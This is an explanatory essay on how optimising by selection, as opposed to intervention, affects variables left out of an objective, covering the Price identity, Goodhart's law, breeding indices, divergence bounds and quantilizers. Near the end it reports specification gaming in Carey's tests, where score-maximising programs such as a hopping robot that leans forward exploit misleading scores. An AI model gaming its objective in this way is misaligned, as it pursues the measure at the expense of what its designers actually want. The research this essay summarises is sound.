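# When Optimising One Thing Leaves Another Unchanged: Selection, Intervention and Statistical Independence

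## Picking options and changing the world

An optimiser is anything that works to make some quantity large, such as a firm chasing sales, a breeder seeking heavier wheat, or a computer program searching for a high score. That quantity is the optimiser's objective, U. Every objective leaves out most of the world. The breeder's may include the weight of the grain but not the colour of the straw, and a hospital manager's may include waiting times but not how gently the nurses speak. Let Y, the unmentioned variable, be a left-out feature that somebody cares about. When the optimiser succeeds in raising U, what happens to Y on average?

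An optimiser may sacrifice what its objective leaves out or leave unrelated things unchanged, depending largely on how it gets its result. If it only picks among existing options, and some quantity Y is statistically independent of its objective U across those options, then Y keeps its average value however hard the optimiser selects, as a short proof shows. If the optimiser acts on the world to raise U, the same independence guarantees nothing, because the action may disturb Y in a way that the ordinary differences between options never did.

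### Two intuitions

The argument that optimising one thing sacrifices another starts from scarcity. Most human arrangements are already a compromise between competing aims, so pushing one aim further usually takes time, money or land from another. *What's measured is what matters*, a study of health care in England in the 2000s, describes a system that combined performance targets with "an element of terror" for those who missed them. Such a system rests on the assumptions that a part can stand for the whole and that gaming and faulty measurement do not matter. A manager who fears losing her job over a missed target has a reason to shift effort away from work that isn't measured.

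In artificial intelligence, the same worry takes a stronger form. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that human preferences are too complex to write down, so AI systems always work with objectives that are wrong somewhere. They grant that most known cases of a system exploiting a faulty objective have been harmless, and that people can typically repair the objective afterwards. But they argue that once a system is capable enough, pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe, and they set out formal conditions for this. The best-known statement of the worry comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that optimisers will often push the variables left out of the objective to extreme values, though *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* calls this not immediately obvious.

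The opposite intuition also has a respectable history, partly in the same field. Researchers who tried to describe actions in formal logic found that they had to state what each action does *not* change. Painting a wall does not move the furniture or alter the date, but a machine that reasons by logic alone cannot infer this unless it is stated. Describing M actions and N properties takes almost M times N such statements, or nearly 10,000 for 50 actions and 200 properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the shortcut researchers wanted, a default rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule is called the common sense law of inertia, and its justification is that most actions do not affect most properties.

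This seems sound as a rule of thumb about a typical action and a typical property. It is less reliable for an action that somebody chose from a great many because of the size of its effect.

When we pick an option rather than act on the world, the second intuition does not depend on a law of inertia. Suppose that, of 200 used cars, 100 are red and 40 have faulty brakes. If 20 of the red cars have faulty brakes, a buyer who insists on red has a one-in-five chance of getting faulty brakes, the same as if he picked a car at random.

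Sacrificing Y, in the sense that matters here, means ending up with a worse Y on average than a random draw from the same options would give. The option with the highest U will seldom also have the highest Y, but that alone doesn't show that Y has been sacrificed, because an option can fall far short of the best available Y and still have an ordinary Y.

### Selection

The option pool is the set of options an optimiser picks from, together with the probability of each. The pool mean of Y is its average over the pool before anything is picked, with each option weighted by its probability. This mean can differ from Y's value in the world today. For example, a family that gives up an unusually quiet house for one drawn at random from the market should expect the market's average noise, which is a loss for the family even though nobody selected for noise.

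Selection means choosing among the options by their value of U, without altering any of them. *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), written around 1971 and published after Price's death, illustrates this with a row of flasks holding a solution at various concentrations. Someone pours a little or a lot from each flask into a separate beaker. The average concentration before selection is what you would get by mixing all the flasks together, and the average afterwards is what you would get by mixing all the beakers. If the person pours more from the strong flasks than from the weak ones, the average rises, although no solution has become stronger. Picking a single book from a bookcase fits the same scheme, with one full beaker and all the others empty.

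*The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, by Hodgson and Knudsen, contrasts the everyday meaning of selection, as in choosing a dish from a menu, with a broader scientific one, a change in the distribution of some property across a population. The property might be the colour of moths or the size of firms in an industry. Selection in this sense can happen with or without a chooser, but it needs a criterion. Price remarks that a housewife who bought "selected eggs" would feel cheated to learn that someone had selected them at random.

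Price's general scheme also allows the items themselves to change between flask and beaker, since offspring differ from their parents. He calls this property change. It is worth distinguishing from selection because a higher average can come from taking more of the good items or from making the items better, and the two have different consequences for the items' other properties.

Another of his examples shows that selection can affect a variable even if the person choosing ignores it. A prospector looks for gold, which he can recognise by its colour. In the local mineral, gold occurs together with silver, which is hard to see. By picking the samples that look richest in gold, he also takes home more silver than a random handful would contain.

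### Correlation and independence

Gold and silver in that mineral are correlated. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It is positive if one tends to be high when the other is high, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if there is no straight-line trend.

Independence is a stronger condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the standard definition: A and B are independent if the probability of both together equals the product of their separate probabilities,

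Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B).

When B has a nonzero probability, this is equivalent to Pr(A given B) = Pr(A), so learning that B happened doesn't change the probability of A. Two variables are independent when this holds for every pair of their values. The used cars meet the condition because one half times one fifth is one tenth, and one tenth of the cars (20 of 200) are both red and faulty.

Independent quantities with finite variance have zero correlation, but quantities with zero correlation can still be dependent. For example, if crops do badly in dry years and wet years but well in between, rainfall and harvest may show no straight-line trend, even though anyone who knows the rainfall knows a lot about the harvest.

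### Intervention

An intervention is an action that sets a variable, overriding whatever would normally have determined it. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob (0 to 3) and on whether the gas is connected. The flame depends on the gas level and on whether someone presses the igniter. The meat, once on the grill, cooks according to the flame. With the knob at 3 and everything else in order, the flame burns at 3 and the meat comes out well done. Suppose someone forces the flame down to 1 by some outside means. The meat comes out rare, but the knob and the gas level stay where they were, because the intervention changes the flame's effects but not its causes.

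In selection, by contrast, someone picks a grill whose flame burns at 1 from a row of such grills, all in ordinary use. Its knob must also be at 1, because nothing else in the model could have produced that flame. Someone who instead sets the flame to 1 directly may find the knob in a different position. So to tell where the knob is, one has to know how the flame came to have its value as well as the value itself.

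In the classic example, low atmospheric pressure is a shared cause of a low barometer reading and a storm, so the two are correlated although neither affects the other. Picking out days with a low reading therefore picks out stormy days, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that the correlation disappears when an experimenter sets the dial independently of the pressure, for instance by following a randomising device. If she checks the pressure first and sets the dial to match, the reading and the storm stay correlated, and she may wrongly conclude that one causes the other.

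In both of these examples intervention cuts a tie that selection would have preserved. It can also create one. The same encyclopedia entry describes an experimenter who gives patients a drug that does nothing for their illness. They recover better all the same, because the act of treating them has a placebo effect. Her action reached their recovery along a causal path, a chain of cause and effect, that did not run through the drug at all. Philosophers who use interventions to define causation rule such cases out and ask for a "surgical" change, one that can affect other things only by way of the variable it sets. Someone who merely wants a higher U has no reason to be so careful. Ordinary interventions come with side effects, and an unmentioned variable may be among the things they touch. (The AI researcher Abram Demski's distinction between selection and control is a close relative of this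 one.)

### Goodhart's law

The best-known discussion of what optimisation does to things outside the objective concerns Goodhart's law, which comes from a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. Its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The setting differs slightly from the one above, in that somebody has a goal they cannot observe directly and optimises a measure that has tracked it in the past.

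In 2017, Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can go wrong, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) worked them out in more detail in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the gap between the measure and the goal. In extremal Goodhart, a relation observed at ordinary values of the measure fails at extreme ones. In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks the relation that made it track the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different aims exploits the choice of measure and so destroys its connection with the goal.

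Selection alone is enough to produce the regressional and extremal effects. Manheim and Garrabrant model selection as a cut-off: a regulator admits every state of the world in which the measure reaches some threshold and rejects the others. The causal effect needs an intervention. In their example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills. If she builds many of them in one area, they alter the wind and make the model inaccurate there, even if it was accurate before. The adversarial effect can arise either way, because the other agent may select or intervene.

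Even without intervention, selecting on a measure can make the goal worse, depending on how the goal and the error in the measure are related. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, note that the four categories were never fully formalised. Their own model treats optimisation as pure selection, keeping only the cases in which the measure exceeds an ever higher threshold. In one version, the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error. The expected goal then rises without limit as the threshold rises, even though the correlation between measure and goal among the surviving cases fades to zero. In a second version, the error produces huge values far more often than the goal does, and huge errors tend to occur where the goal is small. The expected goal then falls towards zero, its lowest possible value.

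Goodhart's law concerns a useful relation that weakens under optimisation. A variable that the objective leaves out may start with no relation to the objective, and the danger then is that optimisation creates a harmful one.

### Two buyers of farmland

An example with invented figures compares the two kinds of optimiser. All plots in a farming district are the same size. They yield an average of 5 tonnes of grain per hectare, with a standard deviation of 1 tonne, and hold an average of 20 pairs of nesting birds, with a standard deviation of 4 pairs. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average; for a bell curve, about two thirds of values fall within one standard deviation of the average. So a plot with 6 tonnes per hectare or 16 pairs would be unremarkable, while one with 8 tonnes per hectare would be rare.

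Two buyers want yield and nothing else. Yield is U. The birds are Y, and neither buyer gives them a thought.

The first buyer inspects 100 plots drawn at random from the district and takes the one with the highest yield. If yields follow a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so she can expect roughly 7.5 tonnes per hectare. She has not changed the land, and any birds that nest on her plot nested there before she came.

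The second buyer takes an average plot, with 5 tonnes and 20 pairs of birds, and raises its yield to the same 7.5 tonnes. To do so, he has to drain the wet corner, spread more fertiliser, spray against insects, plough up the rough strip along the hedge, or make some other change. The two farms can't be told apart by their harvests. To work out how many pairs of birds each buyer should expect, we also need to know how yield and birds vary together across the district's plots and what the second buyer does to his land.

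## Why selection leaves an independent variable at its average

Basic probability is enough to settle the case of the first buyer, who inspects 100 plots and takes the one with the highest yield. The same argument covers any optimiser that picks among options without altering them. The main step is to describe exactly how picking affects the pool of options.

### Selection weights

Suppose an option has probability p before selection and q after it. Its selection weight is

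w = q / p.

A weight of 3 means selection has made the option three times as likely, and a weight of 0 means selection has ruled it out. The weights average 1 over the pool, because p times w is q, and the q's of all the options add up to 1. So selection can make some options more likely only by making others less likely.

If half the cars are red and the buyer insists on a red one, each red car has weight 2 and each of the others has weight 0. Weights describe selection equally well when nobody is choosing. *The 'algebra of evolution'* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) used records from 26 breeding seasons of superb fairy-wrens in Canberra, where 40% of the young birds died in the four weeks after leaving the nest. Each survivor therefore has weight 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and each bird that died has weight 0.

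Taking the best of n random draws is much harsher. Let F(u) be the fraction of the pool whose objective value lies below u, and suppose that ties are too rare to matter. A draw with value u wins only if the other n − 1 draws all fall below it, which gives it the weight

w(u) = n × F(u)ⁿ⁻¹.

With n = 100, an option at the top of the pool has a weight of 100, one at the 99th percentile about 37, and one at the 90th percentile 0.003. The winner comes from the bottom 90% of the pool about once in 38,000 tries.

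### The shift equals a covariance

Write E[Y] for the average of Y over the pool before selection. After selection, each option counts with probability q instead of p, and since q = p × w, the new average is E[wY]. Because E[w] = 1, subtracting the old average from the new one gives

shift in Y = E[wY] − E[Y] = E[wY] − E[w]E[Y] = Cov(w, Y).

The middle expression defines the covariance, Cov(w, Y). It has the same sign as the correlation between w and Y and is zero when the correlation is zero, but it also depends on how widely the two quantities vary. Selection raises the average of Y if it gives more weight to options with a high Y, and lowers it if it gives them less.

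Evolutionary biologists call this the Robertson–Price identity. Y is a trait and w is relative fitness, such as an animal's survival or number of offspring divided by the population's average. Robertson (1966), in *A mathematical model of the culling process in dairy cattle*, reached a version of it while working out how culling cows at the end of each lactation affects a herd. Price (1970) published a general form and was surprised that nobody had noticed such a simple relation before. Morrissey (2020) proves it in four lines in the lecture notes *Analysis of univariate phenotypic selection*.

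The identity has nothing specifically biological in it. Price's own example was a course that students may fail. If the chance of passing varies with IQ, and the course doesn't change anyone's IQ, then the covariance gives the difference in average IQ between the students who start and those who finish. (If the course does change IQs, the full equation needs a second term for property change, which is zero under pure selection.)

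Price also suggested plotting each individual's fitness against its value of the trait and drawing the best straight line through the points. The shift is exactly proportional to the slope of this line, even if the line fits the points badly. He advised anyone with a theory of why dolphins play, or why deer shed their antlers every year, to imagine this graph and ask whether the line would really slope. If it wouldn't, the theory is probably wrong.

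### The selection theorem

The line is flat for an unmentioned variable Y under two assumptions. First, the optimiser's selection weights depend only on U, so any two options with the same U have the same weight. Second, Y is mean-independent of U in the pool, which means that the average of Y is the same at every value of U. This average, μ, is therefore also the pool mean.

Now sort the options into groups with equal U. Within a group all the weights are the same, so the group's average Y stays at μ. In symbols,

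E[wY] = E[w(U) × E[Y given U]] = E[w(U) × μ] = μ × E[w(U)] = μ.

The shift is therefore zero. Selection on U can change the relative sizes of the groups, but Y averages μ in every group, so it also averages μ in any mixture of them.

The proof holds however uneven the weights are. It covers rejecting the worst tenth of the options, taking the best of 100 draws or of a million, and running a lottery that gives better odds to options with a higher U. It also covers repeated rounds of selection on U, because the combined weight is still a function of U.

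The assumption about the weights is easy to violate without noticing. A buyer who finds two plots with equal yields and takes the prettier one has selected on looks as well as yield, and prettier plots may have more birds. Tossing a coin to break the tie would not violate the assumption, and neither would errors in measuring yield, provided they are unrelated to the number of birds.

The theorem is about the average over all the lists of 100 plots that the buyer might have drawn from the district, and it requires independence in the district as a whole. In any one list, the plot with the highest yield might have 13 pairs of birds or 26, and this number need not be close to μ.

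Mean independence is also the weakest condition that keeps the average of Y at μ under every selection rule based on U. If the average of Y is above μ for some range of values of U, a rule that keeps exactly the options in that range raises the average above μ.

Mean independence also follows if we consider only rules that keep every option with U above some threshold, which might suit an optimiser better than a rule that keeps U within some range. If the average of Y stays at μ for every threshold, then the plots that yield more than 6 tonnes have an average Y of μ, and so do the plots that yield more than 7. Removing the second group from the first leaves the plots between 6 and 7 tonnes, so their average must be μ too. The same holds for any other band, however narrow, so Y is mean-independent of U.

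### The best of 100 plots

Suppose yield and the number of nesting birds are independent across the farming district. The first buyer can then expect a yield of about 7.5 tonnes per hectare and 20 pairs of birds, which is the district average for birds. If she had inspected 10,000 plots instead of 100, she could have expected nearly 8.9 tonnes, but still 20 pairs.

Her selection doesn't harm the birds, even though she does nothing to protect them, because she looks only at yield, and in this district a plot's yield carries no information about its birds. In a real district it probably would carry some, since hedges and wet corners are good for birds and bad for grain. How much harm a weak dependence can do depends on how hard she selects, and needs a separate calculation.

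### Grades of independence

Two variables can have zero correlation without being independent. Let U follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Y = U² − 1. Y averages 0 over the pool. Like the harvest and the rainfall, Y and U have zero correlation, although Y depends completely on U. Selecting the options with U above 2, roughly the top 2.3%, raises the average of Y from 0 to about 4.75.

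If the selection is milder and the optimiser keeps the whole upper half of the pool, with U above 0, the average of Y stays at exactly 0, because the half it keeps mirrors the half it discards. So evidence that weak selection leaves the average of Y unchanged doesn't establish that strong selection will too.

Zero correlation is enough in some special cases. If U and Y have a bivariate normal distribution (a joint bell curve), the average of Y can change only linearly with U, and zero correlation implies full independence. Zero correlation is also enough if the selection weights rise linearly with U, because Cov(w, Y) is then a multiple of Cov(U, Y). This second case doesn't cover picking the best of 100, where the weights are very far from linear.

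Objectives with several parts can mislead in another way. For example, suppose a staircase light has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and is on when both switches are in the same position. Let A and B be the positions of the switches, with +1 for up and −1 for down. The two positions are independent, and each is equally likely to be up or down. Let Y = AB, which is +1 when the light is on and −1 when it is off.

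| A | B | A + B | Y = AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

The position of one switch gives no information about the light, so Y is independent of A and of B separately. But an optimiser that maximises A + B picks the case where both switches are up, and then the light is certain to be on. The average of Y rises from 0 to 1, its maximum. Finding that an unmentioned variable is unrelated to each ingredient of a composite score therefore doesn't show that selection on the score will leave its average unchanged. The check has to use the score itself, or all the ingredients jointly if their relative importance may change.

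Mean independence guarantees only that selection leaves the average unchanged. Suppose that in a different district half the plots have low yields, and each of these holds 20 pairs of birds. Among the high-yield plots, half hold 40 pairs and half hold none. The average is 20 pairs at either level of yield, so a buyer who selects for yield can still expect 20. But she now has an even chance of getting a plot with no birds, compared with one in four for a plot picked at random. If somebody cares about whether any birds nest there, the relevant Y is a different variable, and it isn't mean-independent of yield.

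The relation also holds in only one direction. In this second district, selecting for yield leaves the average number of birds unchanged, but selecting for birds changes the average yield, because every plot with 40 pairs has a high yield.

Full independence removes these difficulties. If Y is fully independent of U, then so is anything computed from Y alone, such as its square or whether there are at least 10 pairs, and the theorem applies to each of these. Selection therefore does not change the probability of finding at least 10 pairs, or at least any other number, so it leaves the whole distribution of Y unchanged. In the original farming district, with yield and birds fully independent, the number of pairs on the best of 100 plots has a standard deviation of 4, the same as on a random plot.

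*Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance*, a set of notes by Dekkers, gives a formula for how selection changes the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of variables that follow a bell curve. If an optimiser keeps the top 5% of a pool by U, the variance of U falls by about 86%, and the variance of a variable that has correlation r with U falls by r² times that percentage. The reduction is about 22% for a correlation of 0.5, and zero for a correlation of zero.

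### What leaving a variable out costs

We still lose something by leaving out a quantity we care about. Suppose the true goal is the sum M + Y of two independent quantities, each following a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, and the optimiser selects only on M. On average, the best of 100 options on M is 2.51σ above the pool mean of M, while its Y is at the pool mean of Y, so the goal also gains 2.51σ.

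An optimiser that selected on the true goal, M + Y, would do better. The sum has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or 1.41σ, so the best of 100 gains 3.55σ, about 1.77σ each from M and Y. Selecting on M alone gives a higher M and a lower Y than this, and the total falls short by a little over 1σ. The shortfall is a missed gain, because selecting on M alone still improves the goal compared with a random draw from the pool and doesn't lower Y on average.

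More searching can make up the shortfall, but the optimiser would have to inspect roughly 3,000 options instead of 100 to gain 3.55σ by selecting on M alone.

Animal breeders have long worked with this trade-off, because they usually want several traits at once and must decide which to include in a selection index, a weighted score used to rank the animals. Hazel (1943) reported that an index that weights every trait properly achieves more than either selecting on one trait at a time or setting a separate minimum standard for each. When a breeder considers dropping a trait, Lin (1978), in *Index Selection for Genetic Improvement*, recommends checking how far the correlation between the index and the overall goal would fall, since the gain from selection is directly proportional to that correlation. An economically important trait can contribute so little to the correlation that the breeder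 may as well leave it out.

In the example, M has a correlation of 0.71 with M + Y, and selecting on M achieves 71% of the gain from selecting on M + Y (2.51σ rather than 3.55σ). The loss grows slowly as the objective omits more parts of the goal. If the goal is the sum of 100 independent parts with equal spreads and the objective includes only one of them, the optimiser achieves a tenth of the possible gain. If it includes four, the optimiser achieves a fifth.

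Regressional Goodhart looks similar, but there the measure contains something that the goal does not. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. If goal and noise are independent and both have standard deviation σ, the best of 100 options on the measure is on average 3.55σ above the mean on the measure but only 1.77σ above the mean on the goal. When the objective is M and the goal is M + Y, selecting the best of 100 on M raises both M and the goal by 2.51σ on average.

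This assumes that the parts of the goal are added together. If they are multiplied, selection can make the result worse even though the average of Y doesn't change. Suppose a fund picks the projects with the largest budgets, and the return per pound is unrelated to budget size but averages minus 2%. The average return per pound stays the same, but the fund puts more money into the projects, so on average it loses more than it would by picking at random.

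### Correlated responses in breeding

Breeders select parents to get better offspring. An animal's breeding value for a trait is the part of its merit that it can pass on through the additive effects of its genes. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from differences in breeding value. If the selected parents exceed the average by S, their offspring exceed it by h² × S, a rule known as the breeder's equation.

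When a breeder selects on one trait and ignores another, Y, the offspring may turn out higher in Y, lower in Y or no different, depending on how the breeding values for the two traits are related. This is true however much the selected parents differ from the average in Y. The lecture notes *Selection on Multiple Traits* therefore warn against predicting the change in Y by multiplying the parents' difference by the heritability of Y.

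To get the right answer, take the response in the selected trait U and multiply it by the slope of the line that predicts the breeding value for Y from the breeding value for U. After some cancelling, this gives the breeders' formula for the correlated response:

change in Y = i × h_U × h_Y × r_A × σ_Y.

Here i is the intensity of selection, the number of standard deviations by which the selected parents exceed the average in U (2.06 if the breeder keeps the top 5%). The two h's are the square roots of the heritabilities, σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y among the animals, and r_A is the genetic correlation, the correlation between the breeding values. If both traits are heritable, all the other factors are positive, so the offspring's average Y stays the same only if the genetic correlation is zero.

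The selection theorem leads to the same conclusion if the unmentioned variable is the average Y of an animal's future offspring instead of the animal's own Y. The offspring's average can behave quite differently from the parents' trait. Hajduk and colleagues found an example in data on 3,808 fairy-wren nestlings. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive, so early deaths raised the average nestling mass of the survivors. To compare this with the genetic change, they divided the covariance between mass and survival by the variance in mass, and did the same for the breeding values for mass. The results were 0.108 for mass and −0.025 for the breeding values, the latter indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that something other than mass caused the differences in survival, since mass and survival rose and fell together within seasons and from year to year. Selection of this kind shifts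 the average mass of the survivors without giving them heavier offspring.

When two traits are genetically correlated, selection on one can change the other, even against mild selection in the opposite direction. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* describes 634 Galápagos finches measured in 1976, of which only 15% survived to the following year. Survival favoured heavy birds with deep and, if anything, slightly shorter bills. But bill length has a strong genetic correlation with weight and bill depth, and the next generation had longer bills. Deliberate breeding produces the same effect. When an experimenter selected for eye-stalk length only in male stalk-eyed flies, the females' eye-stalks changed too.

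### An objective that holds a trait still

A breeder may want to improve one trait without changing another, such as getting hens to lay more eggs while the eggs stay the size that shops already sell. If the two traits are genetically correlated, selecting for egg number alone will change egg size too. Kempthorne and Nordskog (1959), in *Restricted Selection Indices*, solved this problem by choosing the weights of a selection index to make the genetic gain as large as possible while keeping the expected genetic change in the second trait at zero.

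In an invented flock, yearly egg number per hen has a standard deviation of 20 and a heritability of 0.25. Egg weight has a standard deviation of about 2.8 grams and a heritability of 0.5. The genetic correlation between the two traits is −0.4, so hens with genes for more eggs tend to have genes for lighter ones. A breeder who breeds only from the top 5% of hens, chosen on egg number alone, can expect the next generation to lay about 10.3 more eggs per hen each year, with each egg about 0.8 grams lighter on average.

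Now suppose she ranks the hens by a score, the number of eggs plus c times the egg weight in grams. From the figures above, the genetic covariance between egg number and egg weight is −8, and the genetic variance for egg weight is 4. The covariance between the score and the breeding value for egg weight is therefore −8 + 4c, which is zero when c = 2. So if she counts each gram as worth two eggs, the expected egg weight doesn't change. The gain in egg number falls by about 16%, to about 8.7, provided that the environment's effects on the two traits are unrelated.

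So she has to include egg weight in the objective to keep it unchanged. The extra term's only purpose is to cancel the other term's tendency to select for lighter eggs, which makes inherited egg weight uncorrelated with the new objective.

Zero correlation is enough here because breeders usually assume that traits and breeding values jointly follow a bell curve. If that assumption is wrong, egg weight may still drift under strong selection on the index, as Y = U² − 1 did. The method also needs accurate figures. If the true genetic covariance in the flock were −10 and the breeder used −8, her eggs would become about 0.2 grams lighter in the next generation.

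## How far selection moves a variable that is not quite independent

Exact independence is rare in practice. Suppose that plots with higher yields in the farming district tend to have slightly fewer birds, with a correlation of −0.3 between yield and number of birds. The selection theorem no longer applies, and a buyer who takes the highest-yielding of 100 plots should expect fewer than 20 pairs. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly she selects for yield and on the shape of the relation, which the correlation only partly describes.

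### A straight-line relation

The loss is easiest to calculate if the average of Y follows a straight line as U rises. The line has a slope of r × σ_Y / σ_U, where r is the correlation and the σ's are the standard deviations. In the district, that means 1.2 fewer pairs for each extra tonne per hectare. If selection raises the average of U by i standard deviations, then

shift in Y = r × σ_Y × i.

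For the best of 100 draws from a bell curve, i is 2.51. The buyer loses 0.3 × 4 × 2.51 ≈ 3 pairs and can expect about 17.

Searching more plots reduces the expected number of birds only a little, because the best of n draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as n grows. With 10,000 plots she can expect 15.4 pairs, and with a million, 14.2. She would have to inspect more than ten quadrillion plots to lose half the birds.

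These figures assume that the line stays straight among the highest-yielding plots, where data are scarce. A sample of 1,000 plots contains only about ten from the top 1%, and their average bird count has a standard error of about 1.3 pairs. Another district could have no birds on any plot in the top 1% by yield and 20.2 pairs on every other plot, which keeps the average at 20. If yields there followed a bell curve, the correlation would be −0.27, slightly weaker than before. The straight-line formula would predict a loss of 1.4 pairs for a buyer who picks from the top 1%, but she would lose all 20.

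### The chi-squared bound

Even if we know nothing about the relation, the shift can't be arbitrarily large. It equals Cov(w, Y), and since no correlation lies outside the range from −1 to 1,

size of shift ≤ SD(w) × σ_Y.

This is a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The variance of w, which is E[w²] − 1, is also called the chi-squared divergence (χ²) between the distributions after and before selection. It is zero if selection changes nothing, and large if some options become many times more likely.

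An optimiser that keeps the top fraction q gives each surviving option a weight of 1/q, so E[w²] = 1/q and Y can move by at most √(1/q − 1) standard deviations. The limit is 1 standard deviation for the top half and 9.95 for the top 1%. The district with no birds on its best plots reaches this limit, so no tighter bound is possible without assuming more than that Y has a finite variance.

Picking one of n equally likely options means q = 1/n, so no number in a list of n can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the list's average. Goroncy and Rychlik trace this special case to papers by Thompson (1935) and Scott (1936).

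Taking the best of 100 random draws spreads the weight a little more evenly than keeping the top 1%. The variance of w is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or about 49, so the limit is 7.0 standard deviations. In the original district that would be 28 pairs of birds, more than an average plot holds, so the limit doesn't rule out losing every pair on such a plot.

A limit on how strongly Y depends on U gives a better bound. Because the weights depend only on U, the shift is also the covariance between w and the average of Y at each value of U. Let η² be the share of Y's variance that this average accounts for. Then

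size of shift ≤ SD(w) × η × σ_Y.

If yield accounts for 9% of the variance in bird numbers, η is 0.3, and the best of 100 plots has at most 8.4 fewer pairs than average. If the relationship is linear, η equals the size of the correlation, and the actual loss is the 3 pairs calculated above. When η is zero, Y is mean-independent of U and the shift is zero, consistent with the selection theorem. For any other η, the bound increases with the number of candidates, n, because SD(w) grows roughly as the square root of n/2. A dependence too weak to matter when choosing the best of 100 may matter a great deal when choosing the best of a million.

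### Quantilizers

A simpler limit applies to quantities that can't fall below zero, such as money lost or the number of people injured. If selection multiplies each option's probability by a factor w that is never more than k, then the average of such a quantity C rises at most k-fold, since E[wC] ≤ k × E[C]. Selecting the top fraction q gives k = 1/q, and selecting the best of n draws gives k = n.

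Suppose one plot in 10,000 hides a disused mine shaft. The chance that the highest-yielding of 100 plots has one is at most 1 in 100, however shafts and yields are related. The chi-squared bound gives a limit of about 7 in 100. For rare harms the simpler limit is often stronger, and it doesn't require the cost to have a finite variance.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a design for AI systems on this bound. Her quantilizer starts from a base probability distribution over actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by the objective and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best one. According to MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), the expected harm from relying on the top 10% is at most 10 times that from relying on the base distribution, and for the top 1% it is at most 100 times.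 No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected objective, because when no weight may exceed 1/q, an optimiser does best by giving the full 1/q to the options with the highest U.

The guarantee offers little protection if the base distribution already carries substantial expected harm, since selection could still increase that harm a hundredfold. Repeated selection also weakens the guarantee. Picking from the top tenth ten times in a row can make a particular sequence of choices up to ten billion times as likely, which matters if the harm comes from the combination of choices. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

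The guarantee also needs a limit on how good the unmentioned variable can be. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) models the true goal as the stated objective plus an unmentioned variable. If that variable never exceeds some ceiling, its shortfall below the ceiling is a non-negative cost, and Taylor's bound applies. Without a ceiling, large benefits can offset large harms in the pool's average. Suppose half the options lose £1 million and the other half gain £1 million. If every option in the top tenth loses money, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth loses £1 million, which is more than any multiple of the average loss of zero.

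Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the true aim was to keep going and cover ground. In all three tasks, programs that simply maximised the score scored well but did badly on the true aim, and the quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping task. It did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the conditions of the guarantee. Carey notes that a trained program only approximates the ideal quantilizer, so training errors could explain some of these results.

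### The KL bound

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is another measure of how far selection has changed the probabilities. It is the average of ln w over the options after selection, and its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Keeping the top fraction q gives a divergence of ln(1/q) nats. Taking the best of n gives ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 3.6 nats for n = 100.

To get a bound from it, measure Y from its pool mean and let t be any positive number. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Applied to e^(tY)/w after selection, this gives

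t × (new average of Y) − KL ≤ ln E[e^(tY)],

because dividing by w undoes the reweighting and brings back the original pool. If Y follows a bell curve, the right-hand side is t²σ_Y²/2. Choosing the t that makes the limit as tight as possible gives

size of shift ≤ σ_Y × √(2 × KL).

Selecting the best of 100 can move Y by at most 2.7 standard deviations in either direction. This bound is close to the largest shift that can actually occur, which is 2.51 standard deviations when Y is perfectly correlated with U.

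The bound requires no information about how Y and U are related, but it assumes that extreme values of Y are no more common than under a bell curve. In the farming district, that assumption guarantees that the buyer can expect at least 9 pairs. The table shows how the limits grow as the search grows, with all shifts in standard deviations of Y.

| Options inspected | Straight line, r = −0.3 | KL bound, bell-curve Y | Chi-squared bound | Largest rise in a non-negative cost |
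|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 100-fold |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 4.1 | 71 | 10,000-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | 5.1 | 707 | 1,000,000-fold |

### Heavy tails

The KL bound gives no finite limit if Y has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. This is because E[e^(tY)] is then infinite for every positive t.

For example, let Y be a loss whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. The average loss is 1.5. If selection raises the chance of a loss above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, the average loss rises by about 15, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.15 nats. If selection instead raises the chance of a loss above a million from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000, the average again rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. So a limit on KL divergence,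 however strict, doesn't limit the average loss.

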